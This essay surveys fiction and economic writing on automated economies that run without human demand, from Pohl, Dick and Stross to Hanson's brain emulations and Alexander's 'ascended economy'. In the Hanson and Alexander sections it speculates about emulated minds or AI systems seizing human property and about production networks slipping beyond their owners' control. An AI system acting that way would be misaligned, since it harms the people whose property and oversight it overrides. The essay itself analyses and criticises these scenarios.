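Butler's people grow dependent on machines because the machines give them what they want. Pohl's "The Midas Plague" begins after those wants have been met, when robots produce far more than anyone can use and the law obliges citizens to use it. Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), a review of the magazine issue in which the novella appeared, describes the resulting class system. People at the bottom must consume enormous mansions, luxury cars and more food than they have time to eat, while people at the top have low quotas and may live in one-room houses. The hero, Morey Fry, is poor, so he works only one day a week and spends the rest of his time consuming.

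Pohl later wrote a prologue that explains the origin of the glut. EBSCO's *Midas World by Frederik Pohl*, an overview of the 1983 book that collects the related stories, traces it to a fusion reactor whose inventor hoped to end scarcity and bring peace. Corporations instead exploited the reactor for profit, and people eventually faced penalties for consuming too little.

According to OverDrive's catalogue entry, Pohl got the premise from Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, who had offered it to almost all his regular writers. Everyone, including Pohl, told him that it lacked all credibility. Interweave Consulting's *Rent Seeking in Science Fiction* (2025) spells out the economic objection, which is that in a market, unwanted goods would lead to falling prices, bankruptcies and idle plants until supply matched demand.

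If the robots could make a hundred pairs of shoes a year for each person, but people wanted to wear out only four, shoes would become nearly free, most shoe factories would close, and output would settle at about four pairs per person. The factory owners would lose money, but everyone would still have enough shoes. The plague happens only if somebody keeps the factories making a hundred pairs per person and deals with the other ninety-six. In the story, the state does this by making each person wear out all hundred.

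The novella therefore separates two things that are often both called "demand", the ability to pay for goods and the desire to consume them. Luxemburg, and the economists who worry that automation will impoverish the people who buy its products, are concerned with people who want goods but can't pay for them. Giving such people money would help. Morey already has more than he wants of everything, so money is useless to him. His society requires that production continue and that nothing go to waste, which leaves people with the job of consuming what is produced.

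Telltale Books' *The Midas Plague* attributes such rules to investors, who expect manufacturers to show higher profits and therefore higher sales every year, which ordinary people have to supply by buying more. That pressure existed in 1954 and exists now, and Pohl knew it from having worked as an advertising copywriter. Economic Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016) quotes the critic Ryder, who thinks Pohl used that experience to show that people can behave like machines without any machine making them do so. *The Sinister Science* (2021) places Pohl among the writers who responded to what people in the 1950s were beginning to call a consumer society. In his story, law replaces the advertising that persuades people to want the extra shoes.

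Morey's marriage suffers because his wife comes from a better family and isn't used to consuming so much. He finally sets his household robots to wearing out his clothes and using up his other goods, and his quota figures become excellent. He expects to be punished when the authorities find out, but they adopt his method everywhere.

In Pohl's ending, robots both make the shoes and wear them out. The only clear beneficiary is Morey, who has his week free again. Ansible's *Frederik Pohl*, a critical review, complains that the ending invites the question "Why now and not before?" A more damaging question is why the factories don't make fewer shoes. The arrangement is stranger than the closed circle of coal and iron that Bukharin thought absurd, because that circle would at least leave a larger mine behind, while nothing remains from making shoes and wearing them out.

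The arrangement is stable, though. It requires no human appetite, and official statistics would show record consumption. Manzotti asks whether AI could replace people as consumers, and Pohl's robots are an early and unflattering example. They use things up as the rules require, so nobody has to ask whether the shoes do anyone any good. In his stories of the 1980s, Pohl turned to robot emancipation, and EBSCO's overview mentions robots with the right to vote. A voting robot might have wants of its own, and then its shoes would count as final demand.

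### Dick's factories without an off switch

Gold also bought "Autofac" and altered it enough to annoy its author, according to Philip K. Dick Fans, a site on Dick's publishing history. Dick's literary agency had received the manuscript in October 1954, six months after Pohl's novella came out. Like the novella, "Autofac" is about factories that deliver more than people want, but it has no ration board to change the rules.

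Kris Yotam's wiki describes a story set five years after a network of hardened automatic factories took over the supply of food and consumer goods during a worldwide war. Cybernetic controls determine what the factories make and deliver, and humans no longer have any input into them. The goods are free and decent, but the factories are using up the raw materials that the survivors would need to make anything for themselves, and the survivors want to take over.

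Three men first wait for a delivery truck and smash its load, but the truck radios the factory and unloads an identical shipment. Next they pretend to be disgusted by the milk and receive a complaints form listing possible defects. None of these would stop production, so they write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The word means nothing, so the factory can't match it to a category and sends a talking machine to collect more information. The men ask it to have the network shut down, without success.

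The episode is funny, and it is also the most exact piece of economics in the story. The factory will correct defects that consumers report, such as sour milk or a torn shirt, but its designers left no box on the form for "we don't need this". An ordinary market needs no such box, because customers who have had enough stop paying and the supplier runs out of money. Dick's survivors don't pay in the first place, so refusing the goods doesn't deprive the factory of anything it needs. It will carry on as long as it can get ore and energy.

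So the survivors target the factories' ore supply. They gather scrap tungsten, which the factories are short of, and pile it where collecting machines from two neighbouring factories will find it. The factories compete for materials, though not for customers, and their collectors begin a fight over the heap that grows into a war. According to The World Dick Made's *Autofac*, a rival from another city apparently destroys the Kansas City factory.

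The plan works, but it leaves the survivors worse off for the time being. The factories turn to making weapons and stop their deliveries, so people who had complained about unwanted milk now have none. Butler's professor would have recognized the problem that a network that supplies everything can be very hard to fight, even when it never fires at its opponents.

When the survivors explore the ruins, they find the lowest level of the factory still working. It is making small metal capsules and shooting them out over the countryside. One has burst, and the microscopic machinery inside has begun gathering material and assembling itself into a tiny copy of the factory. The survivors had hoped to take over the broken factory, but they may have caused it to spread thousands of copies of itself.

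The story has only one generation of factories, and nothing in it depends on a slow accumulation of copying errors like the one in Ely and Szentes's model. This counts against reading it as evolution, with scarcity selecting for factories that copy themselves. Apparently the network could reproduce all along, or else it developed the ability under pressure. The ending does establish that stopping the deliveries was a different task from stopping the producers. The survivors ended all of the network's service to human beings, but the part that gathers material and builds more factories remained.

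Some government or institute presumably had title to the network, but the war left nobody who could exercise it. Dick's factories are therefore close to grade (c), although the law never changed and the machines never claimed anything.

### Stross's companies that own one another

In Stross's *Accelerando*, the law itself makes it hard for a government to regain control of production. The novel follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century and beyond, and its economy begins with a tax dodge. In the first chapter, the successors of Microsoft create subsidiaries and swap ownership so quickly that the company named in a tax demand no longer exists when the demand arrives, though the same staff are still in the same offices, working on the same software.

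Stross's Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away, goes further with a network of more than sixteen thousand companies, which grows every day. Each company has three directors, all of them companies, and is itself a director of three others. When a lawyer rings to ask who runs one of them, Manfred names the companies that serve as its president, secretary and chair. He adds that these companies also hold all its shares and that its regulations are computer code. Because the companies own one another in a circle, no person has a clear right to the profits. Some of the companies hold patents as capital, and a central program files all the companies' accounts and votes in their new directors.

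Manfred built the network to solve the allocation problems that defeated Soviet planners, not to get rich. Its companies pass instructions to one another and so work as a kind of computer. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021), an academic study of the novel, treats this as an attempt to rescue central planning by removing the human planners while still letting the system deal with outside markets.

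The network has a weakness that present-day lawyers would appreciate. Somebody automates the filing of lawsuits, and soon one arrives every sixteen seconds, or 5,400 a day. Many are absurd, such as claims for age discrimination against companies that have never had an employee. Each still needs an answer, and at that rate a week of them would fill every court in the United States. Manfred's wife, who is divorcing him, also gets a court to freeze his assets. Human institutions can still reach these companies, in other words, because the companies exist only as long as courts and registries recognize them. (Programmers later tried to build self-owning software that would rely on courts much less.)

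A few decades on, Stross's narrator reports that self-aware corporations have pushed humanity from the top. Energy brokers have taken Mercury apart to build computers around the sun. People routinely give an AI its own corporation so that the law will treat it as a person. Manfred's daughter Amber, who has travelled to a distant alien network, sees where this might lead. The civilization that built the network has vanished, and its inhabitants are now legal instruments that breed, copy themselves, and capture passing minds to use as money.

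One of these companies is hiding from its creditors by posing as an extinct alien in the shape of a giant slug. It asks Amber's envoy whether "self-owned corporate entities" can make contracts where she comes from, and the envoy replies that she can change corporate law to suit. The novel presents this as farce, but the question is serious for a company without human owners, which can keep its property only where some authority will enforce its contracts.

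Of the four books, only *Accelerando* contains a fully developed grade (c), with no human owners, no human buyers and plenty of trade. Companies in the alien network still face scarcity, mainly of matter and bandwidth, and they buy from one another. Stross answers Luxemburg's question about who all this is for in biological terms. Amber compares the companies to bacteria swapping genes. Those that acquire resources and make copies persist, whether or not anybody benefits. She and her partner then guess that the builders spent themselves out of existence on foreign luxuries, leaving only corporate machinery. They admit that this is idle speculation. The novel shows only the ruins, not the centuries in which owners might have noticed and objected.

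### What shuts people out of Economics 2.0

In Stross's novel, Economics 2.0 replaces capitalism in the solar system. It is a set of algorithms that allocate resources better than any market run by people. Its participants become extremely rich, but unmodified human beings can't take part, and the novel suggests several possible reasons.

In Stross, speed is the most obvious explanation for why people can't compete, but not a complete one. In the passages that Marszalski quotes, some people have moved their minds into computers and made copies of themselves to get more done. They still can't compete, because they remain human and can't work effectively outside human limits.

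Complexity comes closer to explaining why humans can't take part in Economics 2.0. Amber's son Sirhan says that a human being can no more retrain for it than retrain as a seagull. Software extensions would let a person participate fully, but they would replace the continuous train of thought that makes someone a conscious self with a log of bids and requests between software agents. The new participant would be efficient and flexible but no longer a conscious self. A corporate ghost in Amber's alien network likewise calls individuality an unnecessary barrier that makes a capitalist economy less efficient.

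Call to Reason's *A Book*, a blog review from the time of the subprime mortgage crisis, questions whether Economics 2.0 would really be beyond human understanding. It argues that high finance also looks arcane to outsiders, yet anyone willing to make the effort can understand even collateralized debt obligations, the bundled loans at the centre of that crisis. Stross would have to reply that studying a system is different from acting within it. Given enough time, a person might follow a single transaction afterwards and still be useless as a trader. This is plausible, but Stross asserts the limit without demonstrating it.

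A larger gap in the argument is that complexity explains why people lose their jobs and their say in things, but not why they lose their wealth. Someone who can't work in an economy can still own part of it, and if humans had kept shares in the new companies, they could have lived on the proceeds without any surgery. To explain the lost wealth, the novel needs a third reason, the loss of property.

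Stross shows people losing their property in two ways, the first of which is through bad bargains. An official notice warns newcomers to a human refuge near Saturn against signing contracts with anyone running Economics 2.0 or higher, and compares this to sending bank details to an email fraudster. Whoever understands a contract better will tend to get the better deal, and after enough contracts the other side has nothing left to trade.

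The second is a change in the rules. Amber returns from her voyage after about twenty-eight years to find that she is bankrupt. A copy of her who stayed at home had married, had a son, run up debts and died. Courts had meanwhile decided that people are liable for the debts of their other copies, to stop anyone escaping bankruptcy by dying temporarily. With compound interest, Amber owes the son she has never met several times what her ship is worth, so he now owns it. No corporation is to blame, but she loses everything through a rule that didn't exist when she left, and anyone who lives much more slowly than the surrounding economy is in a similar position.

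Marszalski connects Economics 2.0 with "The Future of Human Evolution", a 2004 essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that competition might leave no niche for minds of a human kind. Bostrom worried that efficient successors would have no use for humour, art or friendship, and Stross's log of bids and requests is a good picture of such a successor. Stross and Bostrom reached similar conclusions within a year or so of each other, which is interesting but doesn't make the idea more probable.

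### Served too much, ignored or displaced

| Work | Who owns the machines | What competition does | Are human buyers needed? | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | People | Rewards whoever adopts the best machines | Yes, and human workers too | Well kept, like livestock |
| "The Midas Plague" | People, under state quotas | Very little | No, but something must use up the goods | Served too much |
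| "Autofac" | Nobody who can give orders | Sets factories fighting over raw materials | No, the goods are free | Ignored, then abandoned |
| *Accelerando* | Increasingly, other companies | Favours companies that trade and copy themselves | No | Displaced |

Pohl's citizens and Dick's survivors both get more than they want. The important difference is that Pohl's ration board is made up of people, who can recognize a good idea and who solve Morey's problem as soon as they hear of it, while Dick's survivors have no one to complain to.

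People's responses to the machines change accordingly. The Erewhonians could destroy their machines because they still owned them and the machines couldn't yet repair themselves, but even then the decision led to civil war. Dick's survivors try force and make things worse. In *Accelerando*, people move further away from Economics 2.0, and nobody seriously proposes switching it off.

Residents of the refuge at Saturn get free food, water, air, power, clothing and housing, although they are incomparably poorer than the companies closer to the sun. So even in the bleakest of the four books, people can be displaced without becoming destitute, at least while the companies have no other use for the place. Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando I* describes what happens when people can no longer count on that. The minds of the inner solar system are about to consume what is left of the Earth. Amber's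 family want everyone to leave and put the question to the voters, who elect the party that prefers to stay.

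## Hanson's economy of brain emulations

The refugees near Saturn in *Accelerando* live on what the machine economy can spare. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Robin Hanson both expected people to fare much better under automation. Moravec thought voters would tax automated companies and live on the money. Hanson thought people would own much of the new economy and get rich as it grew, even though nearly all its workers would be computer copies of human minds.

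### Moravec's taxed companies

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing while people earned a living by serving and entertaining one another. A hairdresser can buy food today because farm and factory workers pay for haircuts, but robots wouldn't buy them, so money would accumulate in the automated industries. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", the robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

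Shareholders would prevent that extreme, since they would still collect dividends after the last worker had left. But Moravec doubted that a voting majority would put up with a small class of hereditary owners. The engineer James Albus had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec described another route, where governments tax the robot companies, pay out the money as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth.

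In Moravec's picture of the mid-21st century, taxes are a company's biggest expense and human customers provide most of its income. Voters have corporate law built into the companies' software so that companies don't want to cheat, and law-abiding companies refuse to deal with any that go wrong. Moravec thought this control had limits, because communities that tax too heavily drive companies away, and companies competing for customers learn to manipulate people the way adults distract toddlers.

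In Moravec's scenario, the economy on Earth is grade (a), automated production for human owners and buyers. High taxes and the need for large experiments push research divisions out to the asteroids, where a small colony of robots can build almost anything from local materials. If the parent company goes bankrupt, creditors cannot reach its research division, which carries on without customers, taxes or shareholders. This is grade (c), and Moravec called it "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", as quoted by Elon University.

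Hanson knew this work well. He thanked Moravec for comments on his first essay about uploading. On a mailing list, Hanson (2000) singled out a passage in which Moravec wrote that "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". Hanson's scenario applies that idea to workers.

### Copying a contract lawyer

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) supposed that designing intelligence from scratch would stay too difficult for a long time, but that engineers would learn to copy it. They would take a brain apart, record each small unit and its connections, and run a model of the whole on a computer. They would need to know how a brain cell behaves but not how a brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works. Hanson called the result an upload, and later an emulation, or em. An em is a computer model of a particular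 person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would.

Hanson's example was a contract lawyer. Suppose, using invented figures, that lawyers earn $100,000 a year and that the computer and electricity for an em cost $5,000. Someone offers to pay for a copy of an em lawyer, and she agrees because she thinks the copy would find life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it starts work at once and pays back the loan for its hardware. Lenders profit and finance more copies, and lawyers' pay falls. Suppose this lawyer refuses to make copies that would earn less than $20,000, while an equally good colleague accepts $6,000. The colleague's copies keep multiplying after the first lawyer's have stopped, and before long most contract lawyers are copies of the colleague. Human lawyers then have to compete at $6,000 too.

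In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends this to the whole labour market. He estimates that once 1,000 people's brains have become competing ems and 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds are available, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Copies of the thousand most productive people then earn most of the wages. Many ems run at about a thousand times human speed. Short-lived copies do most of the work, starting in the morning and retiring or ending by the close of the working day. Ems are poor, earning little more than their running costs, but they needn't go hungry, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings.

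Competition in this economy selects for ems who value life even when it is hard. Hanson expected ems who copied themselves just for the sake of it to become numerous for a while and then lose ground, because each copy has to pay its own rent. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, machines that make too many successors take over.

### Doubling every month

A factory today that doubles its machines but not its workforce usually gets less than twice the output. In an em economy, factories can make the computers that run new workers as quickly as they make other equipment, so growth depends mainly on how fast factories can duplicate their own contents. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* quotes Hanson's estimate that this duplication takes one to three months with present technology.

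Hanson also looked at past economic growth. Bostrom reports his figures for the world economy's doubling time: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in the farming era and 6.3 years in the industrial era. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 140 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Two earlier jumps are little evidence for predicting a third, and Hanson called this a weak clue. He settled on one month as a working figure.

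Two years of monthly doubling would multiply output by

$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

or about 16.8 million. Someone who started with $1,000 in shares, earned the same rate of return and reinvested all of it would end up with $16.8 billion at constant prices. If she spent half of each month's gain, her holdings would grow by 50% a month instead of 100%, and she would have about $16.8 million. That is still a fortune, but her share of the economy would have shrunk to a thousandth of what it was. *The Age of Em* predicts this combination, with people's total wealth rising fast while their fraction of the world's wealth falls.

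Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, reviewed the book and then answered Hanson's reply on Econlib (2016). He called the growth forecast the book's craziest claim. He argued that zoning rules, shortages of particular materials or any task that ems do badly could each hold up the whole economy, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the current annual growth rate. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the shift from farming to industry. Caplan replied that an economy that doubles every month has to overcome obstacles at an ever faster rate.

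A rough calculation supports Caplan. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth soon after the thirteenth month. Hanson expects computers to need far less energy for the same amount of thinking, so output could grow faster than energy use. But his estimate concerns factories that duplicate their own machines, which take metal and power to make. Twenty-four such doublings in a row seem very unlikely. Even if growth were slower, the main question about people would still be how they would have any income.

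### Living off capital

People in Hanson's scenario can't earn wages, because ems do any job better and more cheaply. They are rich because they owned everything when the em economy began. They hold land, buildings, patents and shares, and ems have to pay to use them. Slate Star Codex compares these people to a doddering aristocracy who could spend enough on one cheeseburger to keep thousands of ems in luxury.

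This works only for people who own assets when wages collapse. Someone who rents her home and has no savings would lose her whole income. Hanson therefore advised people in 1994 to diversify by buying shares in mutual funds, if necessary with part of their future wages, but he doubted that everyone would. If voters demanded action, he wanted politicians to tax ems and compensate the losers rather than ban copying, though he admitted in a footnote that such a tax would take from poor ems to pay relatively rich humans.

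All this depends on ems respecting human property. Hanson compared the question to why short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people. He answered that short people have tall friends and know that once such killing starts, blond people might be next. Groups that live apart from the rest of society, as slaves have, rebel more often. He advised letting ems live among people and borrow and trade through the same institutions, and he warned against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. Moravec had recommended almost the opposite approach, in which robots have no vote and engineers build them to enjoy their bondage.

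In the book, Hanson compares humans to today's pensioners. Workers don't kill pensioners for their savings, partly because they have ties to them and partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Retired ems would run slowly to save money, so they would be as vulnerable as humans and want the same protection. Alexander thinks they might become a powerful lobby, as American pensioners are.

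Caplan's Econlib review attacks this argument by counting generations. Ems live through thousands of years in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the risk would come to about 40% per human year. His figure corresponds to roughly a hundred generations:

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

The risk depends heavily on the length of a generation. At a thousand times human speed, 25-year generations would give 40 generations in a year and a risk of about 18%. Hanson thinks an em can work for a few centuries before its mind becomes too inflexible. Generations of 200 years would give only five in a year and a risk of about 2.5%. The 0.5% risk per generation is also a guess. Caplan is right, though, that people would be relying on their property rights to last through a thousand years or more of em history, and very few property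 rights have ever lasted that long.

Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry". He expects the em era to last only a year or two by human clocks, which is shorter than a forty-year-old would need her pension to last, and he says he can tell us little about what comes afterwards.

Caplan also objects to Hanson's description of humans as marginal. He argues that nobody feels sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars. In a comment under the Econlib review, Hanson asked readers to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies. In an em economy, the owners' position would be much weaker. A shareholder who checked on her company every three months would find that its managers had lived through 250 years between visits. She might still receive her dividends, but she would have to rely on the managers'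 account of nearly everything else. Hanson later drew on economists' research into the relationship between owners and those who act for them when he criticized the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

### Altering the workers

Hanson's reasons for hope assume that ems remain recognizably human, with friends, a stake in the law and a retirement to look forward to. Alexander doubts they would, because an em's brain is a file. An employer could edit it, test the changes on thousands of copies and restore a backup if the test went wrong. Drugs can already suppress sexual desire, and Alexander expects employers to suppress it in ems almost at once. Employers could also keep a worker's mind from wandering by permanently applying the equivalent of a stimulant to just the brain regions that need it. They could control what the worker wants through the brain's reward centre. Alexander sees almost no interesting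 difference between a world full of such ems and his "ascended economy", which has no people in it.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that human mental habits exist because they were useful. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that people who focus only on their task often lose out to colleagues who understand office politics. He added that Alexander, a psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the kind of hard worker an em economy would copy, and that such people's lives surely have value outside their leisure hours.

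This is a good reply to the claim that the best worker is a thoughtless one, but a less convincing reason to expect little change. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that an em who did the same work on 10% less computing power could take over an industry, so whoever found the right alteration could license it for a fortune. Hanson concedes part of the point in his book, where he expects ems to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex and parenting. He thinks brains are too complicated for anything more drastic early on, and wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once people learned to modify minds substantially. He and Alexander therefore disagree mainly about how long that would take. It might not take long, because em researchers would think a thousand times faster than humans and could experiment on unlimited copies.

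Caplan expects a milder version of the same thing. He thinks employers would choose the most docile workaholics to copy, and he finds this reassuring because docile ems wouldn't rob anybody. He may be right about the robbery, but an em whose employer has removed its interest in other people has no human friends to protect. If it also never retires, it has no reason of its own to defend pensioners, so its employer would decide whether human property was safe.

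### A Disneyland with no children

In the Econlib comments, Hanson also explained that an em economy mostly produces the computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications that ems need to exist. Whether this counts as final demand depends on whether ems are conscious. If they are, renting a computer is household consumption, like a human family buying bread. If they aren't, the same computers are equipment, and the economy is close to a closed production loop with some human shareholders. Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's second post, was reminded of Marx's account of capital goods producing more capital goods, and wondered why the people in charge would allow it.

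Bostrom has described where the second possibility could lead. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he imagines "a Disneyland with no children", a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today but with no conscious beings or anyone else whose welfare matters morally.

Bostrom's 2004 essay on human evolution starts with ems and reaches a similar conclusion. *The Future of Human Evolution, The Modern Chicken Evolution* (2019), a blog post about the essay, summarizes the steps. An em under competitive pressure stops doing its own arithmetic and rents a specialized program for its accounts. It then rents a language program to put its thoughts into words, and later an executive program to make its personal decisions. Each program saves money, and an em that refuses to use them loses business to those that do. If the programs aren't conscious, the em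 ends up as a collection of services that does business under a person's name.

Ems have a better claim to consciousness than most machines, since they reproduce the activity of a brain that was conscious. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on that activity, and not on living tissue, should expect ems to be conscious. Hanson says he leaves this question to philosophers. Caplan accuses him of assuming the answer, because the book devotes hundreds of pages to the lives of ems and very little to those of biological humans. If ems are not conscious, the human shareholders are the only conscious beings in this economy from the start. Even if ems are conscious, competition could still eliminate consciousness from the economy later, through outsourcing or the alterations that Alexander describes.

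Biological humans could still enjoy life while their wealth lasted, but Bostrom is less confident than Hanson that it would last. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, he thinks these humans might lead "poor and meager lives" in a world of many competing machine minds.

### The state of brain emulation

Hanson's scenario needs fast computers, detailed brain scans and good models of individual cells. In 2016, Slate Star Codex reported that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons. Scanning has improved since then. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.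 A map of connections also leaves out much of what determines how each cell responds and how it changes as the animal learns. Simplified simulations based on the fly map have correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding, but nobody has emulated a particular mouse or person.

AI has advanced much faster. Hanson assumed that it would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but AI systems already write software and do other paid office work. Alexander had argued that engineers usually build a new machine before they understand the biological version, as they built aircraft before they understood how birds fly, and so far he seems to have been right. Much of Hanson's economics would also apply to AI workers, since a company can copy a trained AI system as easily as an em and has the same reason to keep copying it until wages approach running costs. His reasons for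 expecting ems to respect human property apply less well to AI systems, which need not start with human friends or a wish to retire.

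## Alexander's ascended economy

Hanson's economy still has something like people in it, in the form of computer copies. Scott Alexander, reviewing *The Age of Em* in 2016, imagined an economy without even the copies. He called it the ascended economy, in which business drifts further from human control until it has no connection with people at all. He got the idea partly from the British philosopher Nick Land, who treats capital as having purposes of its own.

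### Land on capital

Marx wrote figuratively that value grows by itself, but Land means it more or less literally. In "Machinic Desire", in the collection *Fanged Noumena*, he calls capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from what its enemy owns. Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, dates the essay to 1993 and calls its view of time near-mystical, because in it later events seem to cause earlier ones.

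Land's 2014 essay "Teleoplexy" allows a more ordinary reading. It appears in *#ACCELERATE#*, Mackay and Avanessian's anthology of writers who would rather speed up capitalism's changes than resist them. Land points out that asset prices already contain forecasts. If investors expect a robot factory to make money in 2040, its owner can borrow against those profits now and order steel, so a factory that doesn't exist yet affects what steelworkers do today. Nothing has travelled back in time, because investors make the forecast in the present, and they may be wrong.

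Land builds on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described investment as a detour. A fisherman who spends a week knotting a net catches nothing that week but more fish afterwards. Land is interested in what happens when the extra fish pay for more nets, then better nets, and then machines for making nets. He accepts the old complaint that in modern industry the "means of production become the ends of production" as a description, but he doesn't regret it. He expects that prices could eventually steer capital into automation and machines that copy and improve themselves.

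Land's later essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* explains this with two kinds of feedback. A thermostat corrects every departure from a set temperature. In capitalism, trade pays for industry and industry creates more trade, with no set point to return to. Land writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is its "temporary host". He gives human ownership little weight. By 1993 he already thought that scattered, anonymous shareholding had become "vacuously nominal", and in 2014 he blamed the law's poor concept of ownership for hiding how independent automated capital was becoming.

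Feedback of this kind can explain why capital grows, but it doesn't show that capital is an agent. A forest fire also feeds itself without having a plan. Land partly admits this gap in "Teleoplexy", where he says that his theory has a real object only if the self-reinforcing process is real, and that research might disconfirm it. He also dismisses shareholders too quickly, since the many who don't know what they own still receive the dividends.

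### Two versions of the idea

In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander presented the ascended economy as Land's idea but warned that he might be misreading him. He disagreed with Land about whether such an economy would be good, and complained that Land seemed to confuse a maximally efficient economy with God. After readers questioned the idea, Alexander wrote a follow-up post on the same blog, *Ascended Economy?*. He called it only "inspired by" Land because he didn't want to attribute his own mistakes to Land.

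The scenario had also changed. In the review, competition removes people altogether because keeping them isn't efficient. Alexander called this the natural end of an economic system that needs people only as workers, investors and consumers. He thought that most consumers were firms, governments and other organizations, and that companies were therefore already displacing people as consumers. This part of his argument is weak. A bakery that buys flour is a customer, but it uses the flour to make bread for somebody else, and US households still account for most final spending.

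In the follow-up post, Alexander leaves out the sentence about no humans being left. People may be alive and even comfortable, but the economy has nothing to do with them. He also no longer treats this as the natural end of the system. He spends much of the post on reasons why it shouldn't happen, then looks for ways it might happen anyway.

### The battery company

Both versions begin with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a very large yacht. In the second version, Alexander adds shareholders who are saving for retirement. A suburban mother at the end of the chain needs a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the profit as a means to something else.

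He then replaces them all.

| Who goes | Who or what takes over | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | A genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best | Work |
| Workers | Robots | Work |
| Chief executive | A business-running program | Management |
| Shareholders | A venture capital fund that a program runs | Ownership, at least on paper |
| The soccer mother | Trucks that carry raw materials | Demand |

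As Alexander says, the first three replacements are good decisions for any company that wants a higher profit. They don't change who owns the company or who buys the batteries, so it could still be an ordinary grade (a) business, with machines working for human owners and buyers.

The fourth step is meant to change the ownership, and Alexander gives a commercial reason for it. Hedge fund managers get rich by taking a cut of their clients' money, so an automated fund that took no cut would have an advantage. Suppose two funds both earn 8% a year, but one pays a manager 2%. After thirty years, $1,000 has become about $10,000 in the automated fund and about $5,700 in the other. Investors therefore have a strong reason to switch, but the $10,000 still belongs to them. Alexander describes such a fund as one that people send money to and get money back from, and he modeled it on The DAO, a fund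 that followed its members' votes. Automating the fund changes who manages the shares, but the ultimate owners would remain unless the fund also had nobody to pay.

The company has no reason to take the fifth step, because it would lose profit by turning away a mother who can pay. It would lose her as a customer only if she could no longer afford the car or if the truck firms outbid her for the batteries. Even then, the trucks may be carrying ore that will be used to make somebody's refrigerator. One company's move from cars to trucks doesn't cut an economy off from people, so Alexander has to ask his readers to imagine that the same thing has happened everywhere.

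### Steel and mining robots

Alexander's smallest example of a closed production loop has two firms, one that uses steel to make mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will sell its product for money or, if the price is low enough, trade it for the other firm's product. Alexander writes that the two firms could keep trading forever and fill the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anybody wanted either.

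Alexander gives no numbers, but suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots then yield 1,200 tonnes, enough for 120 robots, which yield 1,440 tonnes, enough for 144. The stock grows by 20% each generation, reaching about 910,000 robots after fifty generations.

If people buy some of the steel for bridges and saucepans, their money doesn't help the loop grow, because the loop has no outside source of robots.

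| Tonnes people buy out of every 12 | Growth per generation | Robots after 5 generations | Robots after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 249 | 619 |
| 1 | 10% | 161 | 259 |
| 2 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | −10% | 59 | 35 |

If a robot takes $a$ tonnes to build and mines $b$ tonnes, and $c$ of those leave the loop, the stock changes each generation by the factor

$$g = \frac{b-c}{a}$$

The loop grows whenever $b - c > a$. In this example people can take up to a sixth of the steel before the stock starts to shrink.

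Selling to customers outside the loop slows its growth, so it grows fastest when nobody else wants its products. In an ordinary supply chain, a steel company without customers closes. Competition can make this worse. If two such loops start out the same size, and one sells a sixth of its steel to people while the other sells them none, the loop that sells none is 38 times as large as the other after twenty generations.

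The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general theory of such economies in a paper of 1937. His model has any number of goods and any number of processes for turning some goods into others. Consumption appears only as a cost of production, so the food that workers eat enters the model in the same way as the coal that a furnace burns, and everything beyond these necessities goes into expansion. In the narrower sense of final demand, the model has none. Its two main conditions are

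$$Bx \ge \alpha A x \qquad \text{and} \qquad pB \le \beta\, pA$$

Here $A$ lists what each process uses up, $B$ lists what it produces, $x$ gives the scale of each process, and $p$ gives the prices. The first condition requires each period's output to cover the next period's inputs when everything grows by the factor $\alpha$. The second prevents any process from earning more than the interest factor $\beta$. Von Neumann assumed that every process uses or makes some of every good, and proved that such an economy can grow steadily with $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$.

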